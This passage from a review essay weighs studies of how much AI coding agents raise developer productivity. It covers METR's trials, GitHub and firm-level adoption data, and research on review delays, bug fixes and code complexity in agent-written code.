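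The lower pay probably biased the results in the same direction. Developers who disliked working without AI might have put up with it for $150 an hour, but at $50 more of them would leave or withhold tasks. Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short, and the study would understate AI's benefit.

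When developers run several agents at once, the error in measured time could go either way. A developer may start an agent, work on something unrelated while it runs, and then have to report how long the first task took. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, while counting only the time spent typing and reading makes it look fast, especially if nobody records the time lost switching between jobs. Some developers also said that work done with and without AI differed in quality or in the amount of tests and documentation, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

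METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI had likely sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considered the data very weak evidence of how much more. The lower bound depends on developers correctly judging where AI helps most. That is not a safe assumption, because developers in the first trial were wrong about AI's overall effect. It is more plausible when AI cuts a 20-hour job to two hours than when the difference is too small to notice.

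### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's analysis of METR's published data, found that AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea which tasks AI would speed up, but the evidence is thin because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the large difference it produced, and gave no confidence intervals.

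The gains also varied from person to person. TFD estimated that the developer who benefited most saved 25%, against an average of 7% in the same calculation. It estimated that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the high end of those included.

TFD deliberately leaned towards a high figure, but its figure isn't an upper limit because the method fills the gaps with tasks and people like those METR already had. None of those tasks resembles a job that falls from 20 hours to two. TFD does show that the withheld tasks would have to be very different from the submitted ones, not just a little better, for the result to become a doubling of speed.

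### Which tasks to count

Even if every developer had submitted every task, the result would still depend on which tasks developers do once they have AI, because they choose more of the work that AI speeds up. In May 2026, METR used the example of an engineer to separate three measures. He splits an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, making four of each at an hour apiece. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document.

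His old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so he is 33% more productive on the old tasks. But he will probably use the spare time for more work. If he still spends four hours on each kind of work, he finishes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours before, so he is 50% more productive on the new tasks. The gain in value lies somewhere between. If documents and pull requests matter equally and each is worth little without the other, so that value is the square root of their product, the gain is 41%.

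The gaps between the three figures grow as tools improve. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Anthropic's 800 error fixes are probably an example.

In the second trial, developers in late 2025 listed their tasks knowing that AI existed, and some told METR that they had shifted towards work that suited it. The time saved on those tasks overstates the gain in value, while the tasks that developers withheld make the trial understate the time saved. Nobody knows which error is larger. METR's ordering of the three measures also assumes that developers know how much AI speeds up each kind of work, and the first trial gives good reason to doubt that they do.

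### Two models on one task

One way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same job of speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on new data). They randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's C compiler, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time.

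People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not withhold tasks or avoid the comparison by refusing to work by hand, and a computer could measure the result, which was how fast a script ran.

The pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either adds to a person working alone. It covers a single, easily checked task, the kind agents do best, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its papers. The factor of 1.8 may also overstate the difference in results. The largest savings in speeding up a script usually come early, so the last few hours with Opus 4.6 may have added little, and a slightly better script would be enough to match that result much sooner. Still, the gap between the two models, released within months of each other, was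 larger than the gap between working with and without AI in either of METR's earlier trials.

A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a cheaper way to get a baseline without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person working unaided, then time people doing it with the latest agent. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which would take an estimated 80 hours by hand. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 by the post's estimate, and perhaps ten times as much with experts. The weak point is the estimate for unaided work. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the measured gain would be twice the true one.

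### Short tasks on large projects

METR's first trial took place on large projects, but the tasks were small. Participants said the tasks were typical of their work but "sampled from the small end". METR had asked them to split up anything longer than about two hours. It timed them writing a change and correcting it after review, and left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code.

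At the booking company, that is perhaps 4 of the 16 hours in an average change. If AI cut those four hours by 18%, as it seemed to for the returning developers, each change would take about 43 minutes less, and the team would finish 73 changes a month instead of 70. METR timed only the author, so the result would not include the extra reading a colleague has to do when the agent writes more code than necessary.

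Trials with short tasks can also miss gains. No tool can save more than two hours on a two-hour task, but by late 2026 the best models could finish some jobs that take a person a week. Neither trial could time a developer who hands over several such jobs and reviews them the next morning. Denicola made a similar point in 2025, when he wrote that he would now run all nine of his AI tasks in parallel and spend his time checking the agents' work.

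*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether using AI assistants makes code harder to change later. Developers added to a Java program, some with AI assistants and some without, and other developers then changed the resulting code without AI. Most of the 151 participants were professionals. The researchers found no systematic difference in how easy the code was to change. That is reassuring about code people write with an assistant, but it doesn't cover the much larger amounts that agents now write alone.

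*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested what developers had learned. Some built a web page feature with an agent, and others wrote the code themselves with help from a chatbot. The agent users got more of the first task right and preferred working that way, but they answered questions about their own code less well. Novices with an agent submitted work as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. When everyone then had to extend their code without the agent, the agent users did better only because they had started from better code. They did worse than chatbot users who had done equally well on the first task, though those chatbot users were probably stronger programmers. The comprehension questions are better evidence of a loss of understanding, which timing developers doesn't measure. The METR participants worked quickly by hand because they had spent five years learning their projects,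 and a developer who lets an agent write the code from the start may never learn a project that well.

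## Activity records from developers and firms that adopted agents

METR's second trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers who use records of past work don't have to ask anyone to do that. GitHub stores the date of every commit, and many companies log each issue from the day someone opens it to the day the work goes live, so economists can compare what people did before and after they started using an agent. These records cover far more people than METR could pay, and they include review and release. But nobody assigned the agents at random, so the researchers have to construct a fair comparison themselves.

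### Comparing adopters without a coin flip

Suppose the booking company bought its agent in June and merged 80 pull requests a month in the autumn, up from 70 in the spring. The 14% rise may have little to do with the agent, because the team may always be busier after the summer. A difference-in-differences design compares the company with a similar one that did not buy an agent. If the second company's pull requests rose by 6% over the same months, researchers attribute only the remaining 8 percentage points to the agent. The method assumes that pull requests at both companies would have grown at the same rate without the agent. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the rates were the same before June.

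Because companies adopt agents at different times, a firm that buys one in December can serve until then as the comparison for a firm that bought in June. Economists call this a staggered design.

An event study applies the same idea week by week. Researchers count weeks from when each adopter started and plot the gap between adopters and their comparison group before and after adoption. A gap that stays flat before adoption supports the assumption. After adoption, the plot shows whether the effect grows, holds steady or fades.

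Researchers also have to choose whose adoption of agents to track. Demirer and colleagues follow individual developers, and Chen and Stratton follow firms. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* follows open-source projects and dates adoption to a project's first agent-written pull request.

None of these designs fully removes the timing problem. People often adopt a new tool just as they start a big job, which would have raised their output anyway. Demirer and colleagues call this activity bias and try to estimate its size.

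### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tools each developer used and when they started. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them its records of Copilot subscriptions and use. For other tools, they searched public repositories for traces. Codex gives its branches names that begin with "codex/". Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they used the date of a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date. This way of dating adoption probably favours dedicated users, since someone who tries Claude Code for an afternoon is less likely to save instructions for it.

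Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. The partner also had to have a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks and no recorded use of the tools in the data. Someone who began using Codex in September 2025 is therefore compared with another developer in autumn 2024. They chose this unusual gap because many developers were using agents in private by 2025, so a partner from the same year might have been a hidden user. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years.

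To measure activity bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Docker is the closer parallel to Claude Code because its users also add a particular file to their repository. Adopters of both products were far busier than usual in the first week, but most of the extra activity had disappeared after about five weeks. The researchers therefore prefer the results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, which the table shows.

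| Step in the production chain | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 | Docker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

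The gain from interactive agents shrinks at each step from writing code to releasing it. Adopters changed more than eight times as many lines as before and made about twice as many commits, but published only a fifth more releases. Autonomous agents are an exception at pull requests, probably because they open those themselves. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which human work at each step limits how much of the extra code reaches the next.

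Mert Demirer said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers report doing in minutes what used to take them a day. Such reports can be accurate even when releases rise by only 20%, as the booking company's figures showed.

#### How much the checks remove

Lines of code perform poorly as a measure in the Docker check. Docker writes no code, yet the lines its adopters changed rose by 183%, almost as much as with autocomplete. The increase for GitHub Pro was similar, at 179%, though with a wide margin of error. Line counts are also very uneven, and a single import of someone else's code can outweigh months of ordinary work. Before they started using agents, adopters changed about 26,000 lines a week on average, while the typical adopter changed between 1,000 and 1,600.

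The increase in commits is much more robust. Even if Docker has no real benefit and the entire 23% increase among its adopters comes from timing, interactive agents would still account for a rise of about 86%. Adopters of GitHub Pro made 14% more commits, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a group of about 1,200.

The study gives good evidence that agents raise the number of commits but only modest evidence that they raise the number of releases. Subtracting Docker's 12% increase in releases from the 20% for interactive agents leaves 8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance given the published margins of error. The subtraction may understate the effect of agents, because Docker could itself help people release software, and some of those who adopted it in 2025 were probably using agents as well.

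The release figure also leaves out many people. Demirer and colleagues measure each person's change against their own earlier average, so they had to drop everyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which left only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The result omits developers who finished a first program because of an agent, and teams that update a website continuously without publishing numbered releases.

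#### What the 180% adds up

The study's best-known results are cumulative gains in commits of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% after adding interactive agents, and 180% after adding autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues calculated these totals by adding the 36% gain they measured among people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 to the 109% and 34% gains they measured among people who adopted agents in 2025. The cumulative 30% gain in releases is likewise the sum of 10% and 20%. No group of developers in the data went from no AI to all three tools and increased its commits by 180%, although MIT Sloan's summary could leave that impression.

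People who adopt autonomous agents also use interactive ones about five times as much as before, so Demirer and colleagues separated the two effects by authorship. They credited autonomous agents with commits in the pull requests those agents opened, and interactive agents with the rise in all other commits. If an autonomous agent frees a developer to write more by hand, that extra work counts toward the interactive agent. This doesn't affect the total much, but it makes the split between the two kinds uncertain.

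Demirer and colleagues think their 36% estimate for autocomplete is consistent with the 26% rise in completed tasks that Cui, Demirer and colleagues found in randomized trials. However, those trials counted pull requests, and pull requests rose by only 11% in the GitHub data. Both methods indicate that autocomplete helped, but their estimates of how much differ.

#### Busy and occasional developers

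These averages count each developer equally, regardless of how many commits they make. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 11%. Measuring how much agents increase total software output therefore requires looking at the developers who write most of the software.

The most active developers had smaller percentage gains. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of adopters made 217% more commits, compared with 62% for the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 a week. In a less favorable calculation in the appendix, Demirer and colleagues split developers into ten groups and compared each group's extra output with its own earlier average. The busiest tenth made 12% more commits and opened 9% more pull requests. The tenth who had published the most releases showed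 no detectable increase.

The calculation trims extreme changes, which may hide some of the gain among very busy people. The next tenth of developers did better, with 25% more commits and 10% more releases. But people who had been making very few commits clearly account for much of the 109% average. Large projects depend heavily on their most active contributors, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to gains on those projects.

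#### The jump after November 2025

Demirer and colleagues also separately analyzed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that changes in their output could be matched to calendar dates. Claude Code's effect on their commits fell from its initial peak, stayed roughly level through the summer and early autumn of 2025, and rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. People who adopted Copilot's autocomplete soon after its launch in mid-2022 showed no such rise, and the model behind it hardly changed during the months in question. This suggests that the rise among Claude Code users came more from better models than from practice.

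Another study that Demirer and colleagues cite found that Cursor's users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex work. Message counts measure use rather than results, but the timing matches.

Demirer and colleagues analysed activity only up to early February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared, so their data can't show how far the rise went. Because several stronger models have followed and early adopters are unusually keen, 109% should not be treated as the effect of agents in late 2026. The study gives no way to calculate a newer figure, and it offers even less evidence on whether releases rose along with commits.

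#### What public repositories leave out

The study covers only publicly visible work. Demirer and colleagues checked their sample against GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that it included 24% of autonomous-agent users. The rest used the agent only in private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code. For the users in the sample, 73% of agent use took place in public, so the records describe them reasonably well, but they can't show whether developers who work only in private repositories, such as an engineer at a bank, gained as much.

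The records also don't measure quality directly. A commit that introduces a bug counts as much as one that fixes it, so a bug and its repair add two commits to the total. Demirer and colleagues checked one way agents could inflate the numbers, by splitting work into smaller commits, and found that the average commit did not get shorter.

### 718 firms and their finished work

Chen and Stratton study the private code that Demirer and colleagues couldn't see. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events, such as commits, closed issues and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. About 700,000 people work at these firms, an average of nearly 1,000 per firm. Jellyfish combines code records, Jira issues, calendars and personnel data with usage records for Copilot,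 Cursor and Claude Code. It checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review the conclusions.

Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted a tool early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the adoption date depends largely on office procedure. Before buying an AI tool, a company has to gather information, get approval from its security and legal departments and run a small pilot, and some firms take much longer over this than others. If the delay has little to do with how fast a firm is growing, the slower firms make a fair comparison. However, firms with quick procedures may also ship software faster. That would bias the result if early adopters were already pulling ahead of the rest, but not if their lead was steady.

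With AI assistants, the autocomplete and chat tools that came before agents, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

#### Issues and epics

Chen and Stratton then counted resolved issues and resolved epics (whole features or projects) in Jira. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from no change. The margin of error excludes a rise of more than 12%.

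The booking company's data show no clear rise in finished changes, but they are compatible with a gain of up to 12%. A gain of that size would mean 78 finished changes a month instead of 70, which would easily pay for the agent. The data aren't compatible with finished work growing as fast as pull requests, let alone with the doubling that many developers report.

Firms might also have been finishing the same number of issues, but larger ones. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average issue had grown. This check is useful, but it would miss improvements within an issue of the same size, such as better tests or clearer documentation. Demirer and colleagues have no equivalent check for releases.

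Jellyfish's account of an earlier version, which covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers, suggests that cautious firms gave AI low-risk work such as old bugs and kept it away from new features. That could explain why the figure for epics barely changed. It fits the result for issues less well, because teams usually record bug fixes as issues too, so clearing old bugs should have shown up there.

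#### Slower review

After firms adopted agents, code review took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck, which stopped the extra code from turning into extra software.

The extra revisions and comments suggest that the code needed more work. A larger number of pull requests could explain the longer waits, but it wouldn't obviously explain why a larger share needed changes. Reviewers may also have become stricter because they knew that an agent had written the code, and the records aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

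Jellyfish described the earlier version as showing faster coding and no apparent harm to quality. The August findings on agents are less reassuring.

Other companies' records show a similar pattern in review. LinearB, which also sells tools for tracking engineering teams, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organizations. According to Hyrax (2026), reviewers took 4.6 times as long to start on AI-generated pull requests as on those people wrote without AI. The agents' pull requests were also longer, with a 75th-percentile length of 408 lines, compared with 157 for unassisted ones. The comparison does not adjust for the type of task, so part of the longer wait may come from the kinds of work people give to agents.

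Heavy users describe a similar shift. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites a June 2026 talk in which Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but that checking, reviewing and securing the work now did.

#### Jobs

Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs and others have announced more hiring, so Chen and Stratton also measured employment. They took each firm's total staff from LinkedIn and counted its engineers as the people active on Jellyfish. Neither number changed detectably after the firm adopted agents.

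The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm with 100 engineers could therefore have lost 13 because of agents without the loss being detectable in the study. Firms also tend to change their headcount slowly, and the data stop in March 2026. The result is good evidence against large early job losses at these firms, but it doesn't show what happened later in the year.

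The employment result also helps interpret the output figures. A firm that cut a tenth of its engineers and finished the same number of issues would have become more productive. Chen and Stratton found no clear fall in headcount, so job cuts probably don't explain why finished work rose so little, though the estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule this out completely.

### Why the two studies give such different sizes

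| | Developers on GitHub | Firms on Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | One developer | The whole firm |
| Code covered | Public repositories | Mostly private company code |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | +20% releases | No clear rise in issues or epics, at most +12% |

The table shows results for interactive agents on GitHub and for all coding agents at the firms. Commits rose about five times as much on GitHub as at the firms, and several differences between the studies tend to make the GitHub increase larger.

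The most obvious difference between the studies is who counts as an adopter. Demirer and colleagues include only people who demonstrably used an agent. Chen and Stratton include everyone at a firm that bought one, and many of those engineers may hardly have used it. If an agent doubled the commits of one engineer in five and had no effect on the rest, the firm's total would rise by 20%, the increase Chen and Stratton found. They say uneven take-up is the likely reason their figures are lower than most.

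The second difference is how active the developers were. The typical agent adopter on GitHub made only two or three commits a week before starting, so many adopters were probably hobbyists or people whose main work was elsewhere. Professional engineers are likely to be more like the busiest tenth of GitHub users, whose commits rose 12%. That gain is not far from the other study's result.

Timing may also play a part, because a developer can install an agent just as a new project begins. The extra activity around such moments mostly fades within about five weeks, but the Docker check does not rule out a small part of it lasting. The firm study has less of this activity bias, because a firm's purchase date depends on lawyers and security staff and is unlikely to coincide with a burst of work by any particular engineer. But it could understate the effect, because engineers may have used agents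 on personal accounts before their employer approved one, and their earlier output would then already include some of the benefit.

The firm study more closely matches work on large software projects because it covers professionals working on existing products that customers depend on. However, a purchase date doesn't show who used the agent, how often or for what. A firm where every engineer runs agents all day and a firm with a forgotten subscription both count as adopters, so their average result doesn't represent either firm.

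Both studies find that agents had a larger effect than earlier tools, but that most of the gain did not carry through to finished work. On GitHub, releases rose about a third as much as pull requests. At the firms, finished issues may have risen anywhere from zero to about half as much as pull requests. The rough agreement matters because the studies have different weaknesses. Hobbyists could affect only the GitHub result and forgotten subscriptions only the firms' result, so neither can explain both.

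### Larger gains in companies' own reports

Companies that sell engineering analytics often publish much bigger numbers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It reports that developers completed 66% more epics each and teams completed 34% more tasks. The epics figure seems to contradict Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Hyrax explains that Faros compared the period when each organization used AI least with the period when it used AI most, and had no comparison group. In the booking company's case, this method would attribute the full 14% rise in pull requests to the agent, including the 6 points that a company without an agent also gained. AI use has grown steadily, so the period of highest use usually comes later, and the method attributes the effects of two years of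 hiring, reorganization and ordinary growth to AI. Teams also use AI most when they have the most to build, which is the same problem that Demirer and colleagues measured with Docker.

Epics consist of smaller tasks, so if developers completed 34% more tasks and 66% more epics, the average epic now contains about a fifth fewer tasks than before. Either tasks have become larger or teams have begun to divide their projects into smaller epics. In the second case, the 66% increase partly reflects how teams divide projects rather than how much work they complete. Faros may be counting tasks and epics on different bases, which would weaken this inference.

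Still, the method has the advantage of comparing heavy use with light use. Chen and Stratton can't do that with purchase dates alone, and a firm whose engineers use agents all day may well gain more than the average they estimate. If agents caused a third of Faros' 66%, the gain would be 22%, which is more than Chen and Stratton's estimate allows for the average adopting firm but not implausible for the heaviest users.

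Even in Faros' data, much of the gain in code does not reach finished features. The number of coding tasks rose 210%, about three times the increase in epics. Median review time rose fivefold, in line with the slower reviews Chen and Stratton found, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose 31%.

Estimates of the gain depend heavily on the method. In Jellyfish's benchmark of more than 700 companies, the quarter that used AI most handled twice as many pull requests as the low adopters. Chen and Stratton, using data from the same platform, put the effect of agents on pull requests at 23%. Some of the difference is real, because heavy use should do more than merely having the tool. The rest is a selection effect, since companies that already ship quickly are also likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Twice the pull requests is therefore probably too high a forecast for a team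 adopting agents.

Data from CircleCI, a vendor that runs the automatic tests that check code before and after teams merge it, look less favourable. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI's records of 28 million test runs show flat or falling activity on the main branch and a great deal of activity on other branches. Hyrax reports that the median team's activity fell by 7% on the main branch and grew by 15% on other branches. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years.

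CircleCI's data also lack a comparison group, and teams could be running fewer checks on the main branch because they merge less often, in larger changes. But that doesn't easily explain the failed runs. A failed run on the main branch usually means there is a problem in the team's shared code, and someone has to stop and fix it before the next release.

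## Defects, upkeep and review in projects that use agents

Tests can reveal some faults within minutes, but most others in merged code take weeks or months to appear, and automatic tests never catch some of them. To judge the quality of agents' code, researchers therefore track it after the merge. They mostly use measures that a program can calculate from a repository's history, though each measure misses some problems.

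| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The share of pull requests that a project merges | Faults that reviewers overlooked |
| Survival | How long merged lines stay unchanged | The reason for a change; unused code also survives |
| Later fixes | Commits that repair or undo earlier code | Bugs that nobody has found yet |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds by reading code without running it | Tidy code that does the wrong thing |
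| Cognitive complexity | How hard code is to follow, for example because of conditions inside other conditions | Whether the task needed the complexity |
| Duplication | Blocks of code that appear more than once | Differently worded code that does the same job |
| Incidents | Failures that reach users | Which change caused them, and who wrote it |

Several of these measures are meant to detect technical debt. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) credits Cunningham with coining the term in 1992 for code that a team ships although it isn't quite right. Such code saves time at first but makes every later change take longer, like interest on a loan. If the booking company's agent copies the cancellation rules into three files, the copies cause no trouble until the rules change and a developer updates only two of them.

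### What projects accept

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) uses a version that runs to August 1, 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Codex opened 814,522 of them and Claude Code only 5,137, so an average over the whole dataset mostly describes Codex.

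Acceptance of agents' work depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects merged 84.0% of agents' routine chores and 82.1% of their documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. Projects rejected 46% of the bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which leaves out Codex. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), projects with at least 500 GitHub stars merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%. Agents seem to do best on low-risk work, although reviewers may check documentation less strictly.

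Rankings of the agents are much less reliable. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 45%, against 67% for Cursor and 66% for Claude Code, with Codex in the lead. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* puts Copilot at 68.0% and Codex at 77.9%. The 23-point gap between the two figures for Copilot probably comes from different counting rules, such as whether to include pull requests that are still open. Codex's lead may also be partly due to its workflow. A developer looks at Codex's work before opening a pull request, so the worst of it is never counted, whereas Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request itself, so its failures are counted.

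Agents' pull requests fare worse than human ones from the same popular repositories, according to the survey of earlier work in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). But *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's requests, which took about as long to review as human ones and needed no more revisions than they did. Rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites researchers who read rejected requests and found that reviewers had often abandoned them or that they duplicated other work, though failing builds and tests were also causes.

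### Agents' code after the merge

GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, reported that as AI assistants spread, developers undid or rewrote a growing share of new lines within two weeks. Rahman and colleagues tested whether agents' code is similarly short-lived. They followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, comparing agents' lines with human lines in the same projects. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' lines and human lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

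By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by humans. The ratio of agent to human change rates was 0.83 overall and 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which usually worked under a developer's supervision. Code from Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, lasted about as long as human code.

These figures weight every pull request equally. When every line was weighted equally instead, a few huge requests dominated and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Copied code also distorts the comparison, because about a third of the human lines were in folders for copied libraries or machine-generated files, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. With those folders included, 50% of human lines later changed, up from 30% without them, because updating a copied library replaces all its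 lines at once.

In November, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated the comparison in 88 ways. For the supervised agents, the size of the advantage varied, but its direction almost never changed. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed its code changing sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. After the paper accounted for single commits often changing many lines together, only 3 did, about as many as randomly shuffled labels produced. So the evidence that agents write disposable code is weak.

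#### Bug fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, examined why people changed lines of code written by agents and by humans, using newer data from 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Both kinds of lines changed about equally often overall, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate (confidence interval 6% to 116%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

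The gap per line is small, but agents write more lines. In the invented booking company example, the team went from 7,000 to 14,000 lines a month. If all the new code came from the agent and these rates applied, about 560 of the lines written each month would need a bug fix within six months, up from about 190. The team would have about three times as many lines to repair and only 14% more features.

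When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the bug-fix result changed depending on how they classified commits as bug fixes. In their first study, a search of commit messages for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. This made agents' code appear to need far more preventive upkeep. Without that error, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code.

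Other studies have mixed results. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that developers and agents made 1,543 later commits to 508 files created by agents, and 1,695 to 508 files created by people. Rahman and colleagues, who review the same research, add that most changes to the agents' files extended features, while those to the human files were mostly bug fixes. They also cite Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests had 62% higher odds of needing a fix within 30 days.

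People still do most of this upkeep. They made about 83% of the later changes to the agents' files in the 508-file comparison, and more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's data. In the same data, a 10-percentage-point higher share of agent code in a project was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was a bug fix. The link may not be causal, because a project in trouble might both use more agents and fix more bugs.

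### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied whether a whole project becomes harder to work on after adopting Cursor, which following single lines can't show. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects. They dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file, which the comparison projects lacked. Every month until August 2025, they measured how much code each project added and ran SonarQube, a static-analysis program, on its code.

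Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month and made 55% more commits, but these gains had disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

Complexity can slow later work because a developer, or an agent, has to understand code before changing it safely. He and colleagues estimated this cost with a second model, which relates a project's complexity in one month to the lines it adds in the next. The model uses older values of complexity to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause. The coefficient in their table implies this relationship, with everything else equal:

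lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.72)

The study's table implies that a project twice as complex would add about 39% fewer lines. The study's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from the table. The same calculation gives about 22% fewer lines for the 42% rise in complexity that He and colleagues measured.

A loss of that size can't explain why the whole gain vanished. Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit, according to He and colleagues. They suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor once the excitement faded and they met tasks it handled badly. Some of the data support this, since projects still sped up in the months when developers were editing their Cursor settings. The lasting slowdown may partly reflect disappointment with the tools of 2024 and early 2025.

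The quality findings also have weaknesses. Bigger projects have more warnings, and after allowing for size, He and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The results also depend on the statistical method. One that analyses each month's adopters separately gave a 10% fall in warnings and a 4% fall in complexity, neither distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues reply that many of the monthly groups have fewer than 100 projects, too few for that method to detect much, but they also advise caution. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so most were not large. The effects were weaker, but still present, in projects with at least ten commits a month.

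#### Later agents and written rules

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* used almost the same method on projects that mostly received their first agent-written pull request in spring and early summer 2025. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, neither changed much on average. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. In the second group, it had started to rise two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

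In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the same projects by whether they kept written instructions for AI tools, such as coding conventions, in the repository. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in projects without such files and 27% in those with them, and warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. The instructions didn't seem to slow development much. Commits rose by 28% with them and 38% without, but added lines rose more with them.

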